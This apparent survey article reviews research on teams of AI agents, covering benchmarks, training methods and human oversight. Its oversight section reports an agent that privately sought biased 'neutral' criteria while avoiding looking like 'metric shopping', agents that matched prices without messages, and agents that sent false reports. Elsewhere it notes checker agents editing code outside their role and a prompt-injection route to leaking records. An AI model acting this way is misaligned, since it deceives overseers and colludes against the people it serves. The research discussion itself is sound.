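| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60%, with enforced rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62%, with a lead |

The GPT-5.5 results come from a rerun that CooperBench (2026) published in May. The peer agents in it could share code through Git, so their better score may not be due to the model alone. Git also led to a new kind of failure in 32% of pairs, in which the agents copied each other's work until both submitted the same changes, usually losing one of the features.

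When the team had a lead, that agent wrote its own feature and then merged in its partner's. The two agents also shared a task list and a notepad. In a smaller test, removing the notepad cut the pass rate from 62% to 33%. The team took 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent working alone, because the lead typically spent more than two minutes merging after its partner had finished. The rerun didn't record token use, so the team's advantage of about 6 points may have come from extra computing.

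The Opus 4.6 results come from *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which agents propose working rules after repeated problems. Once the group adopts a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface, the software enforces it, which directly addresses broken promises. In the table, Relic beats one agent by only two tasks out of 47, which could easily be chance, but it beats plain peers by 15. In a separate experiment on larger projects, new agents got 25.4% of the required behavior right without inherited rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

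Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks as broken. Their pairs passed 79.1% of the remaining 469. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, excluding them raises the GPT-5.5 scores to roughly 70% for peers, 77% for one agent and 85% for a team with a lead. The order stays the same, but the agents look much more capable.

People handle this division of work far better. In the version of their paper presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Splitting the work therefore can't explain most of the loss.

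### A fantasy game by up to 80 agents

Anthropic tested teamwork on a much larger project. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic tried five Claude models.

It measured coordination by merge rate and code sharing. The merge rate is the share of proposed code changes that became part of the shared version by the end. Code sharing measures how much of the code in an agent's files other agents wrote, giving more weight to the files where the agent wrote a larger share. An agent that writes 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

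Larger swarms merged a smaller share of the changes they proposed, and the drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but their agents rarely edited one another's files. This may be a reasonable way to divide the work, since human programmers also give each part of a project an owner to avoid getting in one another's way. But somebody still has to make the parts fit together, and a high merge rate doesn't show that anyone did. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

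Assigning roles made little difference. One prompt told the agents which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Another made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Under every prompt, the games ran at speeds people couldn't follow, had inscrutable interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste and says they need a lot of human direction for this kind of work. Since every game was bad, the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's closer cooperation produces better software.

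### Fourteen types of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the records of existing multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The shares below come from just over 200 records.

| Class | Types | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ignoring the task; ignoring the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | A team wrote a Wordle game with a fixed list of words, even after the user asked it not to | 42% |
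| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | A phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing | 37% |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | A team approved a chess program because its code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess | 21% |

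The final version of the paper covers 1,642 records, with similar shares of 44%, 32% and 24%. When three people first labeled the same five records independently, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after they revised the category definitions.

These shares don't measure how much using a team hurts performance, because a single agent can also ignore its instructions, repeat steps or stop too early. Kim and colleagues found that single agents often left out facts they had already established. Only teams can fail because agents withhold information from each other or ignore each other's messages. The records also come mostly from older models such as GPT-4o, and current models may not fail in the same ways.

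Cemri and colleagues expect many of these problems to persist even as models improve, because they think the problems come from how the agents are organized. Clearer roles and other changes to one system, ChatDev, improved its results by up to 15.6%, but it still failed often.

The types of failure also depend on how much the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context. It finds that three of the 14 types (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise in the same form, because they depend on a shared process. New types appear in their place, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

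### Divisions that a single agent would never need

CooperBench divides work more artificially than the other tests. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote both features in less than four minutes, and two agents working as peers finished only 24 seconds sooner. The features overlap by design, and even the reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks, so a sensible manager would give both features to the same programmer. The gap between one agent and two on CooperBench is therefore a poor estimate of what a developer loses by dividing a large project along natural boundaries.

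The hidden-profile test and TeamGym's first comparison split facts among agents even though the facts would fit easily into one prompt. A developer who has all the facts should give them to one agent. But sometimes nobody can do that, such as when two companies negotiate through their own agents and neither will share its files. In such cases, the result from a single agent with every fact shows how much better the group could do, but nobody can use that agent in practice. The useful comparison is then between ways of running the discussion, which made a large difference in both tests.

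A single agent can also face the problem of the lying informant, for example when it reads four websites and one of them is wrong.

The fantasy game divides the work for a more practical reason, which is to save time. Eighty agents working for 12 hours do as much work as one agent running for 40 days, and few people would wait that long. The game is the most realistic of these tests in this respect, but it is also the hardest to score, and Anthropic reports no single-agent version.

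In *TeamBench* (2026), software permissions keep agents in separate roles, so that an agent assigned to check the code can't also rewrite it. Across 13 models, teams rarely beat single agents on average, and the checkers accepted many solutions that failed the tests. Teams given roles only in their prompts passed about as often as teams with enforced roles, but their checkers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often. A developer who wants an independent checker therefore has to enforce the separation in software.

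## Training agents to coordinate

Most of the teams described so far used models trained to work alone. Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. If the score depends only on the model's own answer, the model gets no practice in deciding what to tell another agent. Training agents to work together might therefore fix some of the failures in the teamwork tests.

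### One reward for the whole team

The swarm-training method s³, which Jha and colleagues published in November 2026, trains four copies of one small model together. There are no leaders, roles or turns. Each agent works on its own copy of the task, with a private history and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. It can message one teammate or all of them, and can choose whether to read the messages it receives. Agents get random names in every attempt, so they can't learn a rule such as "agent 1 leads".

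After each attempt, the whole team receives one reward:

$$R = S\,(1-\lambda\cdot\text{share of tokens used})$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The share is the fraction of its total token allowance that the team used. The weight on the token penalty, $\lambda$, is 0.25 and is unrelated to the parallelization exponent. A team that succeeds with 40% of its tokens scores 0.9. A success always scores at least 0.75, and a failure scores zero however few tokens it used, because penalizing failed teams for token use would teach them to give up early.

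Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and training compares their rewards. If $\bar{R}$ is the average of the eight and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation, each team gets the score

$$A=\frac{R-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Training makes everything a team's members wrote more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight teams succeed with a reward of 0.9 and six fail, $A$ is about 1.7 for the successful teams and about −0.6 for the others. $A$ also applies to messages, so an agent gets credit for telling a teammate something that leads to a solution. A useless message from a winning team gets the same credit, but such messages should be about as common in losing teams, so the effects should mostly cancel out over many attempts.

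### Why individual rewards taught agents to stay silent

Training with s³ raised the success rate from 2% to 93% on the number-sharing task from the handoff analysis, where a team has to collect and sort its members' private numbers. Jha and colleagues also tested two other methods with the same number of training rounds. Imitation, in which the model learns to copy its own successful teams, reached 35%. Individual rewards, in which each agent scores only if its own list is right, reached 13%.

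Early in s³ training, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on each agent sending one message to everyone. Most of the remaining failures came from agents that had received every number but wrote one down wrong.

When agents are rewarded individually, sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. It may hurt the sender, because this version compares each agent with all 32 agents that attempted the problem, including its own teammates. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, although teams with silent agents did worse. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone would gain if all contributed but each person does better by letting the others contribute.

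The agents don't seem to have reasoned their way to silence. Silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in only about 1% of their turns, and in nearly half they were still planning to send their number. Many received a teammate's message before sending their own, turned to their inbox, and never sent theirs. Because rewards were individual, training didn't push them to correct this lapse.

In the second task, agents search a branching maze with 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. The team succeeds as soon as one agent gets there. Individual rewards did no harm here. Teams trained with them succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for teams trained with the shared reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can find the exit alone and that teammates' reports help it do so.

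That is a better explanation for why agents read messages than for why they send them, since only the agent that reaches the exit gets the individual reward. Agents may send messages because announcing "I'm checking this branch" keeps teammates out of it, which benefits the sender. They had also learned to make such announcements by copying scripted demonstrations before they received any rewards, and reinforcement learning barely changed the habit.

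### A modest gain in the maze

When Jha and colleagues trained the maze teams without messages, success fell by 19 percentage points, from 90% to 70%. That drop overstates the value of communication, because agents without messages tended to follow one another through the first door on the list. Agents trained alone spread out across the doors and had a best-of-four success rate of 80%. The table compares s³ teams with these solo-trained agents, which had the same training budget and token limits.

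| Number of agents | Team's success rate minus best-of-N, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The gain with six agents is statistically significant, but the gain with four is not after correction for multiple comparisons. In larger groups, independent agents nearly always find the exit, so communication can add little. The practical benefit is a smaller team, since four s³ agents did almost as well as six solo-trained ones.

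About a third of the four-agent gain came from the demonstrations, before reinforcement learning began. Without demonstrations, the trained teams solved 14% of the mazes and solo-trained agents solved 15%. So reinforcement learning improved the agents' use of messages in the maze, but it didn't teach them from scratch to divide the search.

Number-sharing worked less well in larger groups, because every additional agent adds handoffs that can fail. Judging by the published comparisons, teams trained with four agents succeeded about 55% of the time with eight agents and 18% with twelve. With sixteen, they did as poorly as teams using the other methods.

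The models were also tiny, with 0.6 billion parameters for number-sharing and 1.7 billion for the maze. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. They repeated the tests six times, which shows how much results vary between tests but not between training runs. The agents' messages were sometimes false. In about a third of the maze teams that failed, at least one agent had read a false report about the branch that contained the exit, which is a reason to ask how group rewards affect honesty.

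### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trains only the agent in charge. This orchestrator learns when to create subagents and what to assign them, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot keeps them fixed because a right final answer can hide a subagent's mistake and a wrong one can hide good work, which makes it hard to know what to reinforce. Moonshot also found that training the orchestrator and subagents together risked instability. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead trains the main agent and subagents together, and gives subagents credit according to how much their reports contributed.

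K2.5 is the only commercial system that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, could identify as publicly disclosing this kind of training. Kimi's announcement says that the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. Its reward during training has three parts:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + w_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

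The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many pointless subagents, so the second term rewards subtasks that they complete. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot lowers both weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, to zero during training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

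Moonshot limits each run by its "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus, at each stage, those of the subagent that takes longest. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 38 steps, the run has 61 steps in total but only 39 critical ones. Splitting the same work evenly, with 20 steps each, would reduce the critical steps to 21 and leave the total at 61. The limit therefore teaches the orchestrator to balance the work, but it doesn't penalize the computing that extra subagents use.

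K2.5's best-known result, a speedup of 3 to 4.5 times, is also about time, not tokens. It compares how long a swarm and a single agent took to reach the same score on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web. The speedup was largest for the highest target score. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the later K2.6, gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps. *From Delegation to Coordination* points out that time and critical steps can differ, because some tools are slower than others and agents compete for the same resources.

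Running more agents at once doesn't guarantee a bigger speedup. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

The swarm also outscored a single K2.5 agent, with 78.4% against 60.6% on BrowseComp and 79.0% against 72.7% on WideSearch. Much of the BrowseComp gain probably came from shorter histories. A single agent that discarded its history to make room in its context window scored 74.9%, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. Moonshot didn't match token budgets in these comparisons or test a swarm with an untrained orchestrator, so the results don't isolate the effect of training.

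### Learning strategies instead of changing the model

A team can also learn from experience without changes to its models. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) combined three models from different companies: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After the team attempted 15 competition mathematics problems, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to when each model speaks, what it sees and which role it plays. The team kept up to ten strategies. It ran all of them on each new problem, and o3-mini chose the answer with the strongest written support.

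DeepSeek tended to propose unusual solutions, some of which caught cases the other models had missed and some of which were wrong. This led to a strategy in which o3-mini and Claude check DeepSeek's disputed claims without its involvement. On one problem that all three models had got wrong individually, o3-mini supplied the main idea, DeepSeek corrected a counting error and Claude checked the result.

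A second team of three different models learned its own strategies for knowledge and logic questions. The table shows average scores on new problems.

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member, one attempt | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| One model playing every role in turn | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three copies of one model | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Mixed team | 66.7% | 72.8% |

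The second row is the fairest comparison because that model used about as much computing as the mixed team. The mixed team led it by 8 points in mathematics and physics but by less than 1 point in knowledge and logic. In both subject groups, three copies did worse than one model playing every role. The advantage therefore seems to come from combining different models rather than from splitting the work among separate agents. However, the copies were at a disadvantage because the strategies had evolved to suit the mixed team.

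Pappu and colleagues emphasize that in mathematics and physics the mixed team also scored higher than the 59.0% it would have gotten by always picking the best of its members' individual answers. But that figure is based on picking from three answers, while the team's strategies produce up to ten candidates, so some of the difference probably comes from the additional attempts.

The difference between the two subjects seems to depend on whether the team can recognize a right answer. In knowledge and logic, at least one candidate answer was right 87.9% of the time, 15 points more often than the team's final choice. Pappu and colleagues had ten outside models try to tell right reasoning from wrong on eight sets of problems. The easier this was, the more a team improved on its best member, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

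### What untrained agents gain by sharing progress

To judge what training adds, we need to know how well ordinary models do with good instructions and a task that suits teamwork. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared log and told each to claim a different approach. An agent could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and still had to keep some variation of its own. These rules guard against the early convergence that Bakker found when all agents could see everything.

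They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Teams of three finished 4.6% of the games, which would take 13 independent agents to match. Teams of five finished 8.0%, which would take 33. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching their results with independent agents would take 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams used. All the five-agent teams' wins came from four of the 25 games, and the other 21 were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 with or without a team.

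Their explanation is that the games have stages. If $X_{ij}$ is the time that agent $i$ needs for stage $j$, independent agents and a team finish after

$$T_{\text{best}}=\min_i\sum_j X_{ij}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_j\min_i X_{ij}$$

Suppose one agent needs 1 hour for the first stage of a task and 9 for the second, while another needs 8 and 2. Each would take 10 hours alone, but if they share each completed stage, they need only 3. This assumes that sharing takes no time and that the agents can tell when a stage is complete. If the task had only one stage, sharing would be no faster than letting the agents work separately and stopping when the first one finished.

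The team's advantage also depends on how many moves each agent is allowed. On one game, teams of five succeeded 65% of the time, while a single agent given five times the usual number of moves never got above 10%. When the five agents had to share one agent's usual number of moves, they couldn't get past the first level and did worse than one agent. Park and colleagues ran this test on only two games, which they had picked because communication helped there. The test matched the number of moves but not the number of tokens used to think about them.

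The packing experiment matched single agents and teams more naturally, with each side using 180 agent-hours. Each of the 60 single agents and 20 three-agent teams had three hours to write a program that fits irregular pieces into a small rectangle. The best team's program filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best single agent's filled 88.3%.

On Terminal-Bench, where agents can't see the final score while they work, pairs solved 60.7% of tasks and the better of two independent agents solved 62.4%. Together, these experiments add an exception to the earlier conclusion in favor of single agents. Agents without special training can do better as a team if each has enough resources to explore and there is a reliable way to score partial progress.

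### Whether a stronger model makes this unnecessary

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, predicts that AI companies will stop writing roles for their agents by hand. They compare such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to prompts until companies trained models to reason without it. Companies have the computing power to train agents together, and an agent that knows the task can judge better than a programmer how many helpers it needs. Agents that edit the same code or spreadsheet must also learn not to undo one another's work.

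Kimi K2.5 appeared about six months later, which supports the prediction that companies would train for teamwork. Its release doesn't show whether the resulting teams are worth their cost. Ho and Denain acknowledge that many customers may prefer a cheaper answer, and that large gains require work that divides into parts with little shared context. They believe most economically valuable work divides this way, but call the share an open problem. They note that future models might do parallel work internally, without separate agents.

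A simpler objection is that a stronger single model may achieve the same improvement before a trained team does. Five Sonnet 4.6 agents finished 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Park and colleagues write that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on that test. Pappu and colleagues chose weaker models because stronger ones already score too high on several of their tests to leave room for improvement.

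More thinking by the same model can have a similar effect. Jha and colleagues describe Avalon-M1, a 120-billion-parameter model trained to run organizations of agents under a "CEO". Using the same number of tokens, a single agent that thinks for longer achieves about three-fifths of the organization's gain.

But stronger models can also work in teams. Park and colleagues gave four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team trailed for about the first hour but finished with 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Teamwork may therefore still help better models, but on harder problems.

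For a company deciding what to train, the relevant comparison is between a team and a single agent given the same amount of additional training. In the s³ maze experiment, reinforcement learning raised the four-agent team's success rate by 4.7 points, while the best-of-four rate for solo-trained agents fell by 1.6 points. Avalon-M1 is closer in size to the models companies sell, but its developers didn't train a single-agent version on the same tasks.

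## What dividing the work does for human oversight

Training can make a team of agents more successful without making it easier to supervise. The argument that dividing AI work among many parts makes it safer is older than today's agents. There is also a good case for keeping the work in one place, because people then have only one record to read and one process to stop. Recent studies test some of the claims on each side.

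### The argument for narrow parts

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a detailed case for dividing the work among a collection of AI services. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a spacecraft, and some would develop new services. Drexler proposed that together they could provide the same abilities as the single agent that writers on advanced AI had mostly imagined, which pursues broad goals and rewrites itself.

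He accepts that neural networks are opaque and may remain so, but argues that people can still control a system built from them, because developers choose what information each part receives, what resources it can use and whether it keeps any memory after a task. A part can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also test parts separately and reuse the ones that have proved reliable.

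Overseers can also learn from the requests that parts make to each other. A system that organizes food production has good reason to call on services that prepare and deliver food. A call to a service that can synthesize neurotoxins should trigger a warning, even if nobody understands how either system works inside.

Ought (2022), a research nonprofit, makes the related argument that people should supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. A developer who supervises outcomes scores the final results and adjusts the system to raise the score, while one who supervises the process checks whether each step is sensible. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one is relevant and well designed, discard those that fail and combine the rest. A person can judge each of these steps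 without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer this. Some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce outcomes too late to learn from. And a capable system trained on outcomes may learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Short steps also leave less room for long chains of reasoning that people can't follow.

Neither argument strictly requires more than one agent. A single agent could follow the same procedure for the iron question, much as one agent took on several roles in Li's experiment with skills. The advantage of separate agents is that software can give each one different information and permissions, and a person can add a check between one agent's work and the next agent's.

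### What people can see

In the market report example, a supervisor could read the four workers' summaries in under half an hour, but only because they leave out details such as the accounting year. The single agent's history contains all twenty documents, or 300,000 tokens. It has everything in order, though, so a supervisor who doubts a figure can trace it to its source without matching up several logs.

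Messages also don't necessarily reveal why an agent is doing something. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Some groups running Claude Mythos 5 agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favor Rust. A supervisor who read only the messages would have seen a proposal that looked fair, but not the private reasoning in which the agent warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

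Agents sometimes coordinate without sending messages that a human could read. Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which each agent tried to maximize its own profit. Even when the agents had no direct way to communicate, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

A developer can also save the agents' private reasoning, which showed that the proposal was misleading. But a single agent's reasoning is just as easy to save, so this benefit doesn't come from dividing the work. Written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how a model reached its decision.

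The volume of messages also makes oversight difficult. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to read the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Reading them as they arrived would have taken about 85 people working around the clock. They would still have missed most of what the agents wrote, because messages were only a small part of it.

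People can't realistically read the full record of a long single-agent run either. The average agent in that effort wrote 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 16 weeks of full-time work. For tasks of this size, people will have to rely on software to search the record, whether it comes from one agent or many.

Drexler's idea of watching requests works better at this scale than reading messages, because software can check which tools and data each agent used. It works best when each agent has a narrow job. A request for customer records stands out if it comes from an agent that only formats tables, but not from one that does everything.

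### Narrow tasks, general models

Giving an agent a narrow task no longer means its abilities are narrow. Most of today's teams use copies of a general model, so the agent that formats tables can also write software and prove theorems. This makes part of Drexler's argument out of date. He wrote that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", so a vision system wouldn't be able to prove theorems. That is a reasonable expectation if developers train a separate model for each task.

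Limits on an agent's information and permissions don't depend on how capable the model is, as long as software enforces them. Suppose a job involves browsing the web, reading customer records and sending email. A single agent needs all three permissions, so a malicious web page might trick it into emailing the records to a stranger. A developer who splits the job among three agents can keep the records from the one that browses. That agent could still pass on misleading instructions from the web page, but the developer can inspect them before they reach an agent with access to the records.

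Giving new instructions is easier with one agent. A user who changes the goal adds a message to the agent's history, and the agent can act on it at its next step. In a team, the orchestrator may have to pass the change on to each worker, and it can fail to reach any of them correctly. Software can deliver the same text to every agent more reliably, but each worker still has to figure out which parts of its earlier work no longer apply.

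Training can also erode the clear roles that make a divided system understandable. Ought's example is MuZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess. One of its networks represents the position, another predicts what follows a move and a third predicts good moves. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the second network doesn't have to model the game in a way a person would recognize, even though the three look like parts that people could understand separately. Ought expects similar pressure on other divided systems, because training all the parts on one overall score usually raises that score.

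Training methods for teams of agents show this pressure. The s³ method gives the whole team a single reward, and by the end of training, Kimi K2.5's orchestrator gets rewards only for the final result. Neither reward gives agents a reason to keep their messages readable to people. The messages may still be readable, but a developer who relies on reading them would be wise to check them during training.

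Ought's alternative is to train each part on how well it does its own job. That requires people, or models imitating them, to judge many more pieces of work, and a team trained this way may do worse on the final task. Ought acknowledges that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained on overall results performed much better than more structured ones and so replaced them.

### Tracing a failure to its source

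Being able to replace one agent helps only if people know which one to replace. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts find the earliest mistake in each whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments.

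The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same job. It identified the right agent 53.5% of the time with its best method, which was to read the whole log at once. To find the exact step, it did best by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time, so the model barely beat chance at finding the step. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right one.

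Better records make failures much easier to diagnose. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a second collection, of 220 failures, that records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Without a record of what an agent received, it can be impossible to tell whether it ignored a fact or never had it.

| Study and available information | Right agent | Right step |
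|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Even with a full record, the software found the wrong step about two times in three. Newer models would probably do better. But Chen and colleagues' main tests made the job easier than it often is in practice, because the software was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

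Early mistakes were especially hard to trace in Magentic-One, a team of specialist agents under an orchestrator. The tracing software found the right step for only 8% of the failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those that began in the last third. A bad plan may look fine until a later step that depends on it fails.

These results don't show that a single agent is easier to diagnose. Chen and colleagues tested two teams and one single agent, SWE-Agent, which fixes software bugs. They treated its planning and tool use as separate components. With the full record, the diagnostic software identified the right component in 63.6% of SWE-Agent's failures and the right step in 29.6%, compared with about 67% and 31% for the two teams. But the collection included only 44 SWE-Agent failures, and its tasks differed from the teams' tasks. A fair comparison would use failures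 by a single agent and a team on the same tasks.

Identifying the agent that failed also doesn't show which of its actions was wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so software can blame the right agent for the wrong action. With a single agent, it is always clear which agent failed, but knowing that doesn't help anyone fix the failure.

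Responsibility within a team also depends on the rule for assigning it. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if catching the mistake was its job and it could still have saved the task. In the market report, the first rule might put the blame on the worker for leaving out the accounting year, or on the orchestrator for not asking about it. The second rule would put it on the final agent if that agent was supposed to check that the figures were comparable. Correcting any one of these three agents might have prevented the error.

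A developer may be able to improve a system without tracing every failure correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, all three tracing methods identified the web-browsing agent as the most common source of failure, which matched the experts' labels. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to work on first, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know whether a particular report is wrong.

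An error may also have spread to other agents by the time people find it. Suppose a worker misreads a sales figure, and the orchestrator repeats it in briefs to three other workers. Software would have to restore five agents' histories instead of one to return to a checkpoint before the mistake. Otherwise, somebody would have to send corrections and check that each agent had used them.

### When every part has the same fault

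Replacing a faulty agent with another copy of the same model may change nothing, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic warns that these shared mistakes can turn an isolated problem into a failure of the whole system.

The copies' similarity does make faults easier to correct. If a fault comes from the model's training, one retraining can fix every copy, and if it comes from a shared instruction, a developer can change that in minutes. A bad update would also reach every copy at once. In a team of models from five companies, the faults will vary more and need more varied fixes, and the user can't retrain somebody else's model.

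Shared faults weaken the checks between stages, which are among the main reasons for dividing the work. Suppose three reviewers examine a piece of work, and each misses 10% of the flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time, because

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot. For 5% of flaws, all the reviewers fail together. Each reviewer also misses another 5% of all flaws, independently of the others. If $m$ is the share of flaws that one reviewer misses, $s$ the share in the blind spot and $n$ the number of reviewers, the share that gets past all of them is

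$$s+(1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^n$$

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | Practically none | 5.00% |

Three reviewers with the same blind spot together miss 50 times as many flaws as three independent ones would. The third reviewer barely helps, and adding more with that blind spot can't bring the share of missed flaws below 5%. Replacing one of the three with a reviewer that misses flaws just as often, but independently of the other two, would reduce that share to 0.53%.

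Real copies of a model may share more errors than the reviewers in this example. Any two of those reviewers have an error correlation of about 0.47, but repeated answers from one model have shown a correlation of 0.80. In the same formula, a correlation of 0.80 gives a blind spot of about 8%. A single copy misses 10 flaws in every hundred, and two extra copies would catch only about 2 of those 10.

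Drexler anticipated this problem. He wanted the systems that propose answers and those that criticize them to differ in abilities, knowledge and roles, partly to make them less likely to deceive people together. He argued that many different systems would find it harder to coordinate a deception if any one of them could expose it, and if they kept no memory from one question to the next. A team of identical agents with a shared forum and a long history meets few of these conditions.

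Checking is still useful. In Kim and colleagues' traces, central checking was associated with far fewer uncorrected errors, and tests and proof checkers don't share a language model's blind spots. But a second check by the same model is much weaker evidence than its 90% success rate suggests.

### How much people still review

In principle, a person could be the reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines human review at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

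| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company therefore had about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but not enough to keep up. The figures imply that the number reviewed by nobody but the author rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

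The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. That is some evidence that automated review was good enough for this company's work, but it is fairly weak, because security flaws and poor design can go unnoticed for years, and a human reader might matter most for catching those problems. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

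Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. So each change may be taking more work to review just as the number of changes is increasing.

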